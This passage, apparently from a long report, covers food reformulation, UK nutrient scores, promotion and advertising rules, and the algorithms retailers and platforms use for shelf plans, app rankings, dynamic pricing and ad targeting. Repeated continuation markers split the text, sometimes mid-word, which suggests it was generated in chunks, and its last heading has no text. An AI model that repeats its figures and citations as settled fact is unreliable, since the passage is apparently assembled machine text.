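The levy and the nutrient score also set different targets for the same drink. The government's worked examples include a lemonade with 2.5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, plus sweeteners. It owes no levy and scores 0 under the current nutrient model. Under the updated model it scores 2 and counts as less healthy, because a drink gets its first point unless it contains almost no free sugar. *Cereals, soft drinks hit hardest by UK nutrient rule change* (Mishra, 2026) reports that soft drinks, cereals and yoghurt would be among the products most adversely affected by the update.

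### Products that escape England's promotion limits

England has kept less healthy products in 13 or so categories, from crisps to ready meals, away from shop entrances, aisle ends and checkouts since October 2022. Since October 2025 it has also banned offers such as "buy one, get one free" on them. Within a year of the first rules, Goodfella's and Dr. Oetker had brought out pizzas that passed the nutrient score, and Walkers, Tyrrells and Kettle Chips had done the same with crisps, according to *It will sort of drive us to rethink our approach*. Three out of four retailers said that the rules had changed their reformulation plans, as the University of Aberdeen's *Findings of first independent evaluation of HFSS legislation revealed* reports. ("HFSS" stands for high in fat, salt or sugar.)

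Some companies improved their products' scores by taking out fat, salt or sugar, and others by adding fruit, vegetables, nuts, protein or fibre. Adding protein to a crisp can improve its score even if nothing is taken out. This worried some of the health experts interviewed for *The Food (Promotion and Placement) regulations are beginning to shift the onus*. One pointed out that a product sold as lower in sugar may still have plenty of calories, depending on what replaced the sugar.

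There is not yet a good answer for England, or a reliable figure for how far nutrient levels fell. *Protocol for a quasi-experimental analysis*, from December 2025, describes a plan to measure both from retail data, including average changes in sugar, saturated fat, protein and fibre.

In *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (2026), the Obesity Health Alliance, which campaigns for this stricter model, examined products at the aisle ends of one Tesco superstore. It estimated that 45 of the 68 products in the regulated categories pass the current model but would fail the stricter one. This is consistent with bunching, in which companies formulate products to just pass, but a stricter test would fail more products in any case, and the alliance doesn't know which products had been reformulated.

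*Using the Nutri-Score to visualise food reformulation in Germany* provides some evidence on grades rather than legal limits. It compared breakfast cereals from 2019 and 2022 and found that few recipe changes affected a cereal's grade, and that reformulated products, especially those for children, often ended up just below the threshold of the next better grade. But the study used the 2023 version of Nutri-Score, while companies in those years could only have been aiming at an older one, so some of the pattern may be accidental.

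### The case for small cuts

Composition scores can still be useful. Most people don't read nutrition tables, and those who do still have to buy food their children will eat. If a company takes a little sugar or salt out of a product that millions of people buy, they all benefit without needing to notice. The British Nutrition Foundation calls this "health by stealth" and considers it central to improving diets. It judges that compulsory rules and taxes tend to bring faster and broader progress than voluntary pledges.

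The liking curve favors gradual sugar reduction because it is nearly flat around its peak. In the biscuit equation from the first section, cutting sugar from 24 to 22 percent lowers predicted liking by only 0.04 points on a nine-point scale. Cutting it to 18 percent, three times as far, lowers predicted liking by 0.36 points, nine times as much. A company can start with the small cut, and if its customers get used to the new taste, the peak moves to a lower sugar level and the company can cut again. The hazelnut spread could go from 50 to 36 percent sugar in seven steps, each removing about 5 percent of the remaining sugar, instead of losing a fifth of its sweetness at once.

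A public score also gives every company the same target, so no company has to be the only one selling a less sweet yoghurt. *Beyond Nutrient Profiling*, a review from July 2026, cites an analysis of 39 studies that found front-of-pack labels can lead companies to reformulate, though the size and direction of the changes vary. In the UK, the Department of Health and Social Care's *NPM consultation stage impact assessment* (2026) estimates that applying the updated model would bring society a net benefit of £33 billion, at a cost to business of £165 million a year. The estimate depends on how companies and shoppers respond.

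The levy is the strongest evidence in favour. Its threshold was crude and companies reformulated drinks to just below it, yet it still removed more sugar than most campaigns could expect to. It worked because many drinks were well above 5 grams when it arrived and because water and sweeteners could replace the sugar. A threshold gives companies much less incentive to reformulate a cookie that is far above it, and none to cut more sugar from a drink that is already just below it. Chile addressed this by announcing several successively stricter limits in advance.

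### What composition scores leave out

All these scores are based on the composition of 100 grams of food, but two foods with the same composition can be very different to eat. Processing mostly doesn't affect the scores. Replacing sugar with maltodextrin puts the cereal bar into Nova group 4, the ultra-processed foods, if it wasn't there already, but the UK score reflects only the reduction in sugar. One exception is that the updated model counts the sugar in puréed fruit as free, but not the sugar in whole fruit, so a product scores worse if its apricots are puréed.

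Texture doesn't count either, although it affects how fast people eat. A company could make the bar softer and easier to chew without changing any number in the table. Energy density (calories per gram) does count, but fibre or fruit can offset its points.

Portion size doesn't affect the score either. Under the Department of Health's guidance, the score is always calculated per 100 grams, so a 40-gram bar and an 80-gram bar made from the same mixture get the same score. The bean burger's Healthy Eating Index was likewise the same whether or not people finished it.

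People can easily cancel out a small improvement in a recipe by eating more of the product. The reformulated cereal bar has 13 percent less sugar than the original, so someone who eats 15 percent more of it gets the same amount of sugar as before and 15 percent more calories. A program given only the recipe and its score cannot detect this effect, but purchase data, like those from Chile and the levy, can reveal it once the product is on sale.

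## Shelf placement, online ranking and pricing

Where a shop displays a product affects its sales, even though the recipe stays the same. Retailers decide which products to stock, how much shelf space to give each one, which to show first in an app and what prices to charge. They now use software to help with all of these decisions, usually to increase sales or margin, which is an item's price minus its cost to the shop.

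### Shelf plans

Researchers have treated shelf space as an optimization problem since the 1970s. *Cloud-Native Generative AI for Automated Planogram Synthesis* (2026) credits Corstjens and Doyle with the mathematical foundations. Their model accounted for each product's margin, how its sales responded to extra space, and how it affected the sales of other products.

Bhattacharyya, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *OPTIMUS*, describe a current system at Lowe's, an American home improvement chain. It plans shelves for refrigerators, but the calculation would work just as well for cereal. The program estimates from past sales how many units of each product a store would sell, then gives the product a value:

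value = expected units × (w₁ × price + w₂ × margin + w₃)

The weights set how much the retailer cares about revenue, profit and the number of items sold. Another weight penalizes changes to the existing range. The program then finds the set of products with the highest total value that fits on the shelf.

The program divides the floor between product groups by using curves that relate sales to space. The curves flatten because a second bay of crisps adds fewer sales than the first. On a logarithmic curve, going from one bay to two adds as many sales as going from two to four.

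Over ten runs, sales rose by an average of 11.8 percent and margins by 9.5 percent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared results before and after each change but reported no comparison with unchanged stores, so the season or general growth may explain some of the rise. A supermarket could add a weight for nutrition to the formula without changing the rest of the method.

### One slot at the end of an aisle

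A product's position in a store affects its sales, as does the amount of shelf space it gets. Medical Xpress' *End-of-aisle displays encourage consumption of alcohol and fizzy drinks* (2014) reports that displays at the ends of supermarket aisles raised purchases of the displayed carbonated drinks by 52 percent, spirits by 46 percent, wine by 34 percent and beer by 23 percent.

Suppose a shop can fill its one free slot at the end of an aisle with either cola or bags of satsumas, and every item in the shop has a margin of 50 pence. The figures in this example are invented, except for the 52 percent.

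| Per week | Cola | Satsumas |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sales | 200 | 150 |
| Increase at the aisle end | 52% | 40% |
| Extra sales | 104 | 60 |
| Extra margin on the product | **£52** | £30 |
| Share of extra sales taken from similar products | 70% | 20% |
| Extra margin for the shop | £15.60 | **£24** |

A program that considers only the displayed product selects cola, as would any model that, like OPTIMUS at present, treats products as independent. But most people who pick up the cola would otherwise have bought another soft drink. Once the program subtracts those lost sales, satsumas are the better choice, even though health plays no part in the calculation. If the cola's maker offers £10 a week for the slot, cola becomes the better choice again, at £25.60.

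The lost sales also matter for health, because the display adds 104 cola sales but only about 31 soft drink sales in total. The 52 percent increase in the real study also covers only the displayed drinks, so the effect on how much people drank was probably smaller.

### England's placement rule

England's rule on less healthy products takes some of these choices away from the retailer. It applies to stores with more than 185.8 square metres (2,000 square feet) of sales floor, according to *Protocol for a quasi-experimental analysis*, and it covers the online equivalents of entrances, aisle ends and checkouts. In the example, the rule would exclude a sugary cola, but the shop could still choose a diet cola over the satsumas.

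The best evaluation so far comes from the University of Leeds and used store-level sales data from Asda, Morrisons, Sainsbury's and Tesco, according to the university's *Positive impact of supermarket junk food restrictions revealed*. The University of Aberdeen reports that less healthy products in the regulated categories fell from 20 of every 100 items sold before the rule to 19 afterwards. BakeryandSnacks' *Less healthy food rules slash HFSS sales by 2 million per day* (2025) gives the estimated reduction as two million items a day.

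A fall from 20 to 19 is about 5 percent. That is much smaller than the 52 percent for displays, but it can affect annual sales as much because most products are on ordinary shelves most of the time. If a product spent a tenth of the year at an aisle end and sold 50 percent more while it was there, losing that position would also cut its annual sales by about 5 percent.

Some of the fall may have other causes. Food prices rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, which changed what people could afford. Reformulation could also explain part of it, since a crisp that now passes the nutrient score may no longer count as less healthy, even if people buy as many packets as before. The rule seems to have caused shoppers little trouble, as British Baker reports that 56 percent of those surveyed hadn't noticed any change. These results predate the ban on "buy one, get one free" offers.

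### Fruit and vegetables at the entrance

Retailers can also display healthier food prominently. Vogel, Crozier and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of supermarket fruit and vegetable placement on store sales*, studied a discount chain in England that moved fresh produce close to the entrance in 18 stores and stocked a wider range of it. They compared these stores with 18 similar ones that kept a smaller range at the back.

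When the change took effect, each store sold about 2,525 more portions of fruit and vegetables a week than predicted (95 percent confidence interval 775 to 4,115). By six months, the estimated effect had shrunk by almost half and could have been due to chance.

The trial's main outcome was whether households bought fresh produce, measured from the loyalty cards of 580 women. After six months, the share that did was 3.3 percentage points higher with the new layout, but the confidence interval ran from 2.5 points lower to 9.2 points higher, so the layout may have produced a useful gain or none. The researchers could not assign stores at random, the pandemic made recruitment difficult, and the design cannot separate the effect of position from that of the wider range. The evidence supports Vogel and colleagues' conclusion that the change "may improve" purchasing and diet, but probably nothing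 stronger.

### How apps rank food

The top of an app's screen is a prominent position, like the end of a supermarket aisle, but what it shows can differ for every customer. *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood* (Granado, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes how Latin America's largest food delivery platform fills its home screen. A model scores collections such as "Japanese Food" or "Free Delivery" using their popularity, their similarity to the customer's past orders and the time of day. The team trained it to identify which of two displayed collections a customer had ordered from. They used orders rather than clicks because people often click while just browsing.

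Collections near the top get more orders partly because of their position. To correct for this, iFood showed randomly chosen collections in 0.5 percent of recommendations and trained later versions on the results. In a year of experiments, the improvements raised the app's conversion rate (how often customers place an order) by 1.4 percent. An earlier change had raised it by 0.58 percent, which brought in hundreds of thousands of extra orders a month. Some of those orders will have replaced home-cooked meals or deliveries from rivals, so they don't show that people ate more.

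Supermarket apps can learn from longer histories. *CASE* (2026) predicts which of a customer's past purchases they are due to buy again. *T-REX* (2026) uses more than a million shopping sessions to predict categories of food instead of particular products. Researchers tested both by hiding each customer's last basket and checking how well the model predicted it, so a model with a perfect score would suggest exactly what customers were going to buy anyway.

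Payment also affects what customers see. *Unified Supervision for Walmart's Sponsored Search Retrieval* (2026) describes a model that finds suitable paid listings for a search. Training it on relevance ratings raised the share of relevant products in the top 25 from 79.4 to 87.3 percent. Adding data on how customers had engaged with each product raised the share only to 87.7 percent, but also brought more of the high-engagement products into the list. A sugary cereal and a plain one are both relevant to a search for "cereal", so engagement could easily determine which of them appears.

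Other systems aim directly for profit. Heng (2026), in *StoBasket*, proposes a program that looks at a customer's basket and chooses which offers to make. In one example the basket contains burger patties with a margin of $1.50. Premium patties have a margin of $3.00, half of customers would accept the switch, and showing the offer costs the shop 10 cents:

expected gain = 0.5 × ($3.00 − $1.50) − $0.10 = $0.65

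Cheddar has a margin of $1.20, a 10 percent chance of selling and a display cost of 5 cents, so its expected gain is 7 cents. Its expected gain could be higher alongside the premium patties, because shoppers who accept the patties are more likely to want cheese. In simulations based on Instacart shopping data, the best possible offers added about 47 cents of margin per basket.

Heng works for Tote AI, a company in this business, and has tested the program only in simulations. Apart from differences in margin, the objective treats replacing food (switching to premium patties, which leaves the number of burgers unchanged) the same as adding it (putting cheddar in the basket).

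### Popular recipes and healthier rankings

Popularity is a poor guide to nutrition. The survey *Advancing Sustainability via Recommender Systems* (2024) describes work by Trattner and colleagues, who found that recipes on popular websites were quite unhealthy and that users interacted most with the least healthy ones. A recommender trained on those interactions moves such recipes up the page, where more people see and click on them. Random sampling like iFood's can remove the advantage of a good position, but if people prefer less healthy food, the model will still learn that preference. A model like *CASE* has a different weakness, since it repeats each household's existing diet, whether good or bad.

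The simplest remedy is to adjust the ranking. *Food Recommender Systems* (2017) gives this formula:

new score = predicted preference × (13 − FSA score)

The FSA score is based on the UK Food Standards Agency's traffic-light colours for fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt, and runs from 4 for the healthiest recipes to 12 for the least healthy. To favour healthier recipes, the ranking multiplies each recipe's predicted preference by 13 minus its FSA score. Suppose a model predicts a preference of 0.9 for a burger with an FSA score of 11, and 0.4 for a lentil soup with a score of 5. The burger's new score is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the soup's is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so the soup ranks first even though the customer is much less likely to want it. In tests, the healthiest rankings were extremely inaccurate and still not especially healthy.

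*MealRec+* (2024) compares this kind of weighting with a constraint that removes every meal with an FSA score above 8. The constraint made the suggested meals healthiest, lowering the average score to 7.6 in one dataset, but the remaining suggestions matched people's tastes poorly. Weighting improved healthiness less but kept the suggestions more accurate.

These tests probably exaggerate what customers would lose. "Accuracy" means agreement with people's past choices, so recommending the soup counts as an error even to someone who would happily have tried it. An experiment with real users can detect that willingness. According to the 2024 survey, Starke and colleagues re-ranked recipes and made the pictures of healthier ones more attractive, which led to healthier choices without lowering satisfaction. None of these results shows what a retailer would lose in sales.

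Measures of health can be just as loose. *GLEN-Bench* (2026) uses one that counts a recommended food as suitable if it shares at least one required health tag with the user, so a low-sodium biscuit could pass for someone who also needs less sugar. *An LLM-RAG Approach for Healthy Eating Index-Informed Personalized Food Recommendations* (2026) uses a better measure, the Healthy Eating Index, and reports that a language model's advice raised the average score by 6.45 points out of 100 in a simulation. The simulation applied the suggested changes to people's recorded diets, as if everyone had followed the advice.

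### Suggested swaps

Shoppers follow some of the advice they get. In *Effect of food swap recommendations on the healthfulness and carbon footprint*, Grummon and colleagues (2026) asked 1,201 American adults to shop in a realistic online store once a week for three weeks. The first visit was the same for everyone. On the next two visits, one group saw suggestions for healthier swaps, another for lower-carbon swaps, and a third for swaps that were both healthier and lower-carbon. A control group saw no suggestions.

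| Swaps | Change in healthfulness, compared with the control group (1–100 scale) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Health | +4.7 | 3.3 to 6.0 |
| Climate | +2.4 | 1.1 to 3.7 |
| Both | +4.0 | 2.7 to 5.4 |

The scale is converted from the UK nutrient score, and two points on it normally equal one original point. The health swaps therefore improved the average product by a little over two original points, about half of what the reformulated cereal bar gained. This is good evidence that suggestions change what people select, because the researchers assigned the groups at random. However, the shopping was simulated. The score is also an average over the selected products, so it does not measure whether people put more food in the basket.

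The store only suggested these swaps. An app could instead make the healthier product the default and let customers change it back, which might have a larger effect but could annoy people who wanted the original.

### AI shopping assistants and smart trolleys

AI assistants make defaults more important. EMARKETER's *Grocers race to release AI assistants* (2026) describes assistants that turn a photo of a handwritten shopping list into a full cart within seconds and can carry advertising. If the list just has "yoghurt" on it, the assistant could pick the customer's usual yoghurt, the one with the highest margin, a sponsored one or one with less sugar, and many customers will probably keep whatever it picks.

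Walmart announced in November 2026 that its assistant, Sparky, had increased basket size by 40 percent (Best, 2026, *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals*). Sparky may not have caused all of that increase, because customers choose whether to use it. Someone planning a week's meals has more reason to ask for help than someone who only needs milk, and would have bought more anyway.

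Smart trolleys, which have a screen on the handle, raise the same problem. Hamish Armstrong of City St George's, University of London, describes a study of 12,418 shopping trips at a German supermarket chain. People who used the screen spent 32 percent more and bought 25 percent more items than those who didn't. The heaviest users also bought more items but spent no more. In a separate pilot, the most engaged users seemed to be looking for better value, according to *As AI carts enter stores, brands face a new battle for visibility* (Ataman, 2026).

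*Smart Mobile Advertising at the Point of Purchase* (Streicher, Büttner and Estes, 2026) provides stronger evidence because the study's assistants handed out the trolleys. Over eight days, 1,236 shoppers in a European grocery store got either an ordinary trolley or one with a screen that advertised discounted products as the shopper entered each part of the store. Assignment was not fully random, since some shoppers took their own trolleys at busy times.

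Shoppers with screens bought more of the advertised products, although 88 percent of all shoppers bought none of them. Those with screens also bought more of the other products in the same categories, and this increase was proportionally larger. An advertisement for one brand of crisps may therefore increase sales of crisps in general, unlike the invented cola display, which mostly took sales from other drinks. The shoppers with screens also bought a greater variety of products, so they were not just stocking up on one item. But receipts from a single trip can't show whether they bought less the following week or ate more.

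The screens advertised strawberries and milk as well as beer and chocolate, so a shop could use them to sell more fruit. No published study seems to have measured whether AI assistants change how healthy people's baskets are. Walmart or another retailer with an assistant could find out by giving it to a random half of its customers and comparing the nutrients and calories the two groups buy over several months.

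### Instacart's price tests

Retailers can also change a product's price without changing its recipe. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, bought the pricing software firm Eversight in 2022 for $59 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Instacart shuts down dynamic AI pricing experiments following scrutiny of its tests* (2025). Instacart began offering retailers price tests on individual items in 2023, and Quartz reports that it limited the tests to 10 partners.

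Suppose a shop tests two prices for a jar of peanut butter that costs it $3.00, showing $4.00 to half its customers and $4.40 to the other half. If the first group buys 100 jars and the second buys 94, the shop earns $100 at the lower price and $131.60 at the higher one. A program that maximizes margin will choose the higher price and probably try an even higher one next.

In December 2025, Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union published tests of Instacart's prices. Quartz reports that 437 shoppers in four cities filled Instacart carts at the same time. Lozo's *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows* (2025) mentions about 200 volunteers and 20 items, which may describe only part of the work. FOX 7 Austin's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash* (2025) reports that shoppers saw nearly three out of four items at more than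 one price. Reuters' *Instacart Ends AI-Based Variable Pricing After Consumer Ire* (2025) reports that some prices were up to 23 percent higher than what others saw for the same item.

Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) estimates that the experiments could cost a family up to $1,200 a year. This is best read as an upper limit because, if a program assigns prices at random, a family will pay more for some items and less for others, and only an unlucky family would keep getting the higher prices. The larger cost could come later, if retailers used the results to raise prices for everyone.

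Reuters had reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was questioning Instacart about the tool. The company ended the tests on December 22. The program was meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay, much as chains charge different prices in different shops, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

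The published findings concern fairness and cost, and don't show whether the tests made healthy food cheaper or more expensive relative to other food. A retailer could use the same method to find the smallest discount that gets people to buy more vegetables. Instacart has now promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store will "see the same prices". Read literally, that promise still allows prices to change from hour to hour and a retailer to send one family a coupon.

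## Advertising and personalized offers

Instacart varied the price each shopper saw. Advertising platforms such as Facebook and TikTok vary who sees an advertisement, and restaurant apps can vary both the advertisement and the price. Their programs learn from people's responses to earlier offers, and the advertiser chooses which response counts as success.

### How a platform chooses who sees an advertisement

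An advertiser gives the platform an advertisement, a budget, an audience (which can be as broad as every adult in the country) and a goal, such as clicks, video views or purchases. Each time someone opens the app, the platform holds an auction for the free space. In simplified form,

bid for one view = payment per purchase × predicted chance of a purchase

The advertiser decides what a purchase is worth, and the platform's model predicts the chance from the person's past behaviour. Suppose a crisp maker will pay $2 per purchase (all the figures are invented):

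| | Weekly crisp buyer | Occasional buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying after seeing the advertisement | 4% | 1% |
| Bid for one view | 8 cents | 2 cents |
| Chance of buying without seeing it | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Extra purchases per 1,000 views | 2 | 5 |

If the best rival bid is 5 cents, only the weekly buyer sees the advertisement. The company wanted to reach people who buy crisps, and the model identified those who already eat a lot of them, though nobody at the company or the platform decided to pursue that group.

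The company is also wasting money, because most of those people would have bought the crisps anyway. Purchases after an advertisement are a proxy for purchases caused by it. The platform can measure the advertisement's effect by withholding it from a random group and comparing that group's purchases with everyone else's. A program that used this comparison would target the occasional buyers in the example, but heavy buyers may sometimes respond more. *Would Reducing Children's Exposure to Food Advertising Prevent Unhealthy Weight Gain?* describes an experiment with 433 adolescents in Uruguay, in which a burger commercial influenced menu choices most among boys who regularly ate burgers.

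Children rarely pay for anything online, so a model optimized for purchases would tend to show them fewer advertisements. A model optimized for video views could show them more if they watch cartoon advertisements to the end more often than adults do. It will then favour accounts that behave like children's, even if it has no data on age. Advertisements shown to children may also cost less, since banks and car makers have little reason to bid for that audience.

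### What audits of advertising platforms have measured

Researchers have measured this kind of skew for other products. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) tested job and housing advertisements on Facebook and found that delivery differed significantly by gender and race despite neutral targeting. The advertisement's content and the advertiser's budget both contributed. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) explains that the program's goal can also contribute to the skew, because a program that maximizes an action will favour a group that takes it more often.

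*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) examined the advertisements people received. Among advertisements for which the advertiser had set no targeting, the deceptive share was 1 to 5 percentage points higher for Hispanic participants.

These audits covered jobs, housing, finance and scams. They make it likely that snack advertising is also skewed towards heavy buyers, but they did not measure it. A food audit would be practical, since *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) has already recorded more than 24,000 TikTok advertisements to study how an account's behaviour and the price of the phone affect which advertisements the account receives. A food audit could vary whether the account repeatedly watches pizza videos, instead of varying the price of the phone.

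*US Children Bombarded By Online Junk Food Marketing* (Thompson, 2026) reports a study which found that American children and teenagers see nearly 4,000 digital junk-food messages a year, or about 11 a day. That figure doesn't show how many of the messages an algorithm aimed at them.

### Mondelēz's advertising system

Mondelēz's $40 million tool, AIDA, makes the advertisements that such platforms deliver. The company built it with the advertising group Publicis and the consultancy Accenture, and expects it to cut the cost of producing marketing content by 30 to 50 percent, according to ARY News. Mondelēz has used AI-generated content for Chips Ahoy and Milka. In October 2025, the company expected the tool to produce short television commercials in time for the 2026 holiday season.

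Jennifer Mennes, who runs digital marketing at Mondelēz, told Food Dive that the company wants to personalize its advertising and raise "engagement and conversion", which takes more content than traditional methods can supply. Cheaper content also lets the company test more versions of an advertisement on the same budget. Suppose the versions have an average click rate of 1 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best of ten versions will average about 1.31 percent, and the best of twenty about 1.37. Halving the cost of each version, and so testing twenty instead of ten, therefore raises the click rate by only about 5 percent if everyone sees the same version. The gain could be larger if different groups prefer different versions and the company can find the best one for each.

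AIDA also has a health-related constraint. It must not produce a picture of 18 cookies or 15 pieces of chocolate because, Mennes says, "we don't want to show overindulgence". Lawyers review every advertisement before release. The constraint is sensible, but it applies to each picture separately and doesn't limit how often a person sees pictures of three cookies or account for how many cookies that person already eats.

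### Offers in restaurant apps

A restaurant chain with its own app knows what each customer ordered, when, and which discounts worked, so it can send a coupon to a lapsed customer and offer a dessert to a regular. Chains report the results to investors as a few totals. Starbucks splits sales growth at established shops into changes in the number of transactions and in the average amount spent on each. McDonald's has reported sales to loyalty members and how many members were active in the previous 90 days.

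A program could try to increase either visits or order size, and the choice affects what people eat. Suppose a customer visits four times a month and spends $10 each time. The app can offer a 300-calorie dessert for $1.50, which the customer accepts on half the visits, or $3 off one extra visit. On the extra visit, the customer eats a 900-calorie meal instead of a 700-calorie dinner at home.

| Per month | No offer | Dessert offer | Extra-visit coupon |
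|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 4 | 4 | **5** |
| Average order | $10.00 | **$10.75** | $9.40 |
| Total spending | $40 | $43 | **$47** |
| Extra calories eaten | 0 | 600 | 200 |

A program would pick the dessert to maximize order size or the coupon to maximize visits. The coupon brings in more money and adds fewer calories, although that would change if the customer came in for a milkshake between meals. The figures that Starbucks and McDonald's give investors don't separate these cases or show what the apps' models optimize.

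### How much food marketing changes eating

Most of the evidence that advertising affects eating comes from experiments that showed everyone in a group the same advertisements, so it concerns advertising in general rather than algorithmic targeting. In *Association of Food and Nonalcoholic Beverage Marketing*, Boyland, McGale and colleagues (2022) reviewed 96 studies of children and adolescents and found that food marketing raised intake by 0.25 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.35). With an effect of that size, about 60 percent of the children who saw the marketing would eat more than the average child who didn't, compared with 50 percent if the marketing had no effect.

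The effect on choice was larger, with an odds ratio of 1.77. If half of children would pick a snack without marketing, about 64 percent would pick it with marketing. The randomized trials alone gave a slightly smaller effect on intake, 0.20, and the reviewers rated their certainty as moderate because results varied a lot between trials. The reviewers found only one study that measured body weight, and it found no significant association.

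A later review, *Food marketing, eating and health outcomes in children and adults* (Boyland, Muc and colleagues, 2025), also covered adults. It estimated an effect on consumption of 0.31 standard deviations and an odds ratio of 2.45 for choosing unhealthy food. Many individual trials of television advertising found no significant effect on at least one outcome, as is expected when both the trials and the effect are small.

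*The impact of food advertising on children's daily energy intake*, a trial by Boyland, Coates and colleagues published in April 2026, measured the effect in calories. It tested 240 children aged 7 to 15 at schools in Merseyside, in north-west England. On one day the children spent five minutes with advertisements for food brands such as McDonald's and Cadbury, and on another, at least two weeks apart, with advertisements for non-food brands such as Lego and Nike. After each session they could eat as much as they wanted of a snack and, about two hours later, lunch.

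After the food advertisements, the children ate 58 more calories at the snack (95 percent confidence interval 22 to 94) and 73 more at lunch (30 to 115), or about 15 percent more at each. Parents' reports suggest that the children didn't compensate by eating less in the evening, but those reports covered fewer than a third of the test days.

This is good evidence of a short-term effect, but the effect may be smaller at home, where children can look away from an advertisement and don't usually have free food in front of them. The trial also can't show whether the effect persists after months of advertising.

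### Logos without food

Researchers know less about advertisements that show only a brand. In the Merseyside trial, these increased snack intake by about 35 calories, compared with 86 for advertisements that showed products. At lunch, the increases were 68 and 77 calories, respectively. The differences between the two types of advertisement were not statistically significant, but the confidence intervals are wide enough that brand advertisements could have a much weaker effect on snack intake. The lunch result alone suggests that brand advertising can make children eat more.

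Other studies are less clear. *Impact of food, beverage, and alcohol brand marketing on consumptive behaviors* (Boyland, Davies and colleagues, 2025) pooled five studies and found no significant effect on consumption, but most of the research it reviewed tested branded packaging rather than advertisements. In *Are we Lovin' It?* (Ferneyhough, Evans and colleagues, 2026), 191 British adults viewed photographs of billboards and bus shelters edited to carry only logos. Logos of unhealthy food brands did not significantly raise cravings or intentions to buy. Two of the researchers work for the Obesity Health Alliance, which campaigns against this advertising, so they had no incentive to report a null result. But showing people eight logos once is a weak test of the influence of brands they have known since childhood.

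### The UK restrictions

Since 5 January 2026, the UK has banned advertisements for less healthy food and drink on television between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., and in paid online space at any hour. The nutrient score described earlier helps determine which products count as less healthy. The online ban applies regardless of who sees the advertisement, so regulators don't need to know how a platform chose its audience.

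The UK rules exempt companies with fewer than 250 employees, as Mishcon de Reya's *UK advertising rules on less healthy foods enter into force* explains. The ban also doesn't cover billboards or social media posts that a company publishes without buying ad space. Retail Gazette's *Junk food chains getting around advert rules by using social media* (2026) reports the charity Bite Back's complaint that the largest fast-food chains reach young people through such posts.

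The most disputed gap is the exemption for brand advertising, set out in the UK government's *Response to brand advertising exemption from advertising restrictions* (2025). A company may advertise its name, or a range of products, if the advertisement doesn't depict a specific less healthy product. The range may share its name with such a product if the brand was in use before 16 July 2025. A platform can therefore still learn which people respond to a chocolate company's logo.

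The government expects the restrictions to remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets, and Dalton (2026), then the public health minister, put the health benefits at about £2 billion. Divided among roughly 14 million children, the calories come to about 500 per child a year, or 1.4 a day. The children in Merseyside ate about 500 extra calories over four five-minute sessions of advertising, so the estimate doesn't depend on a large effect. But a change of 1.4 calories a day would be very hard to detect in a survey of children's diets.

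### Early rulings and results

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces the rules, published its first four rulings on them in April, and the supermarkets Iceland and Lidl were among the first companies to have advertisements banned. In July it ruled against an Instagram advertisement that showed two M&M's characters, one green and round, the other yellow and oval, with no packaging or sweets. Mars argued in the case, *Mars Wrigley Confectionery UK Ltd*, that the characters stood for the whole brand and also appeared on clothing and gifts, but the ASA decided that the oval shape depicted Peanut M&M's, according to Just Food. The ASA rebuked Mars again in December (Bhowmik, *Mars rebuked again by UK watchdog over HFSS ad rules*, 2026). Delivery platforms that pay for advertisements must also comply with the rules (Lewis Silkin, *Less healthy food ads ASA serves up a healthy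 selection of rulings*, 2026).

Business Quarter's *Advertising restrictions reshape British Christmas campaigns* (2026) reports that XR, an advertising technology company, found substantially fewer identifiable less healthy products in this year's Christmas campaigns. Advanced Television's *HFSS restrictions hit short-term sales potential* (2026) reports that System1, which tests advertisements, saw its predictor of short-term sales fall by an average of 8.3 percent in the affected categories, while its measure of long-term brand-building barely changed. These are predictions rather than actual sales figures, and they don't measure what children ate.

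Some advertising has probably moved outdoors. Ferneyhough and colleagues cite a finding that food companies' spending on outdoor advertising rose by 28 percent after the government first proposed the restrictions. The evidence they cite on outdoor bans is mixed. Households bought less unhealthy food after Transport for London restricted advertisements on its network, but a similar policy in Bristol produced no significant change in what people said they ate.

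Advertisements for products that pass the nutrient score can still air at any time. The Obesity Health Alliance checked the commercials shown before 9 p.m. during the final of *Britain's Got Talent*, a popular family programme. It could identify seven products in the regulated categories. All seven passed the current score, but six would fail the updated one. The government has consulted on adopting the updated score for the advertising and promotion rules, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Why we are taking action on less healthy food and drink* (2026) estimates that the change could prevent up to 110,000 cases of childhood obesity.

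### Objections and replies

In the Merseyside trial, children ate more of the snacks and lunches even though these were unbranded and different from the advertised products. This is evidence against the common defence that food advertising moves customers from one brand to another without making anyone eat more.

Companies also complained that the British rules were hard to follow. In the government's consultation on the brand exemption, 35 of 65 respondents said the draft did not make clear how it treated brand advertisements. The government replied that some complexity was inevitable, but amended the text to protect long-established ranges that share a name with one product. The M&M's ruling suggests that the complaint had merit, since Mars could not have predicted the outcome from a nutrition table.

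Health campaigners say the exemption considerably weakens the ban, according to BMJ Group's *Junk food advertising ban "loopholes" need to be closed, campaigners say*. The government replies that it doesn't want to "pigeon-hole" brands as unhealthy, and that companies free to advertise their names have a reason to improve their recipes and promote the healthier ones. That incentive is weak for a chocolate maker, which can advertise its name without changing any recipe.

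US advertisers oppose a bill to ban junk-food advertising to children, arguing that it may discourage "lawful advertising for ordinary food and beverage products", including restaurant advertising, according to MediaPost's *Ad Groups Raise Concerns Over Bill Banning Junk Food Ads To Children* (2026). A published nutrient score would address part of that objection, because a restaurant could check each dish before paying to advertise it.

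## What feeding trials show about ultra-processed food and overeating

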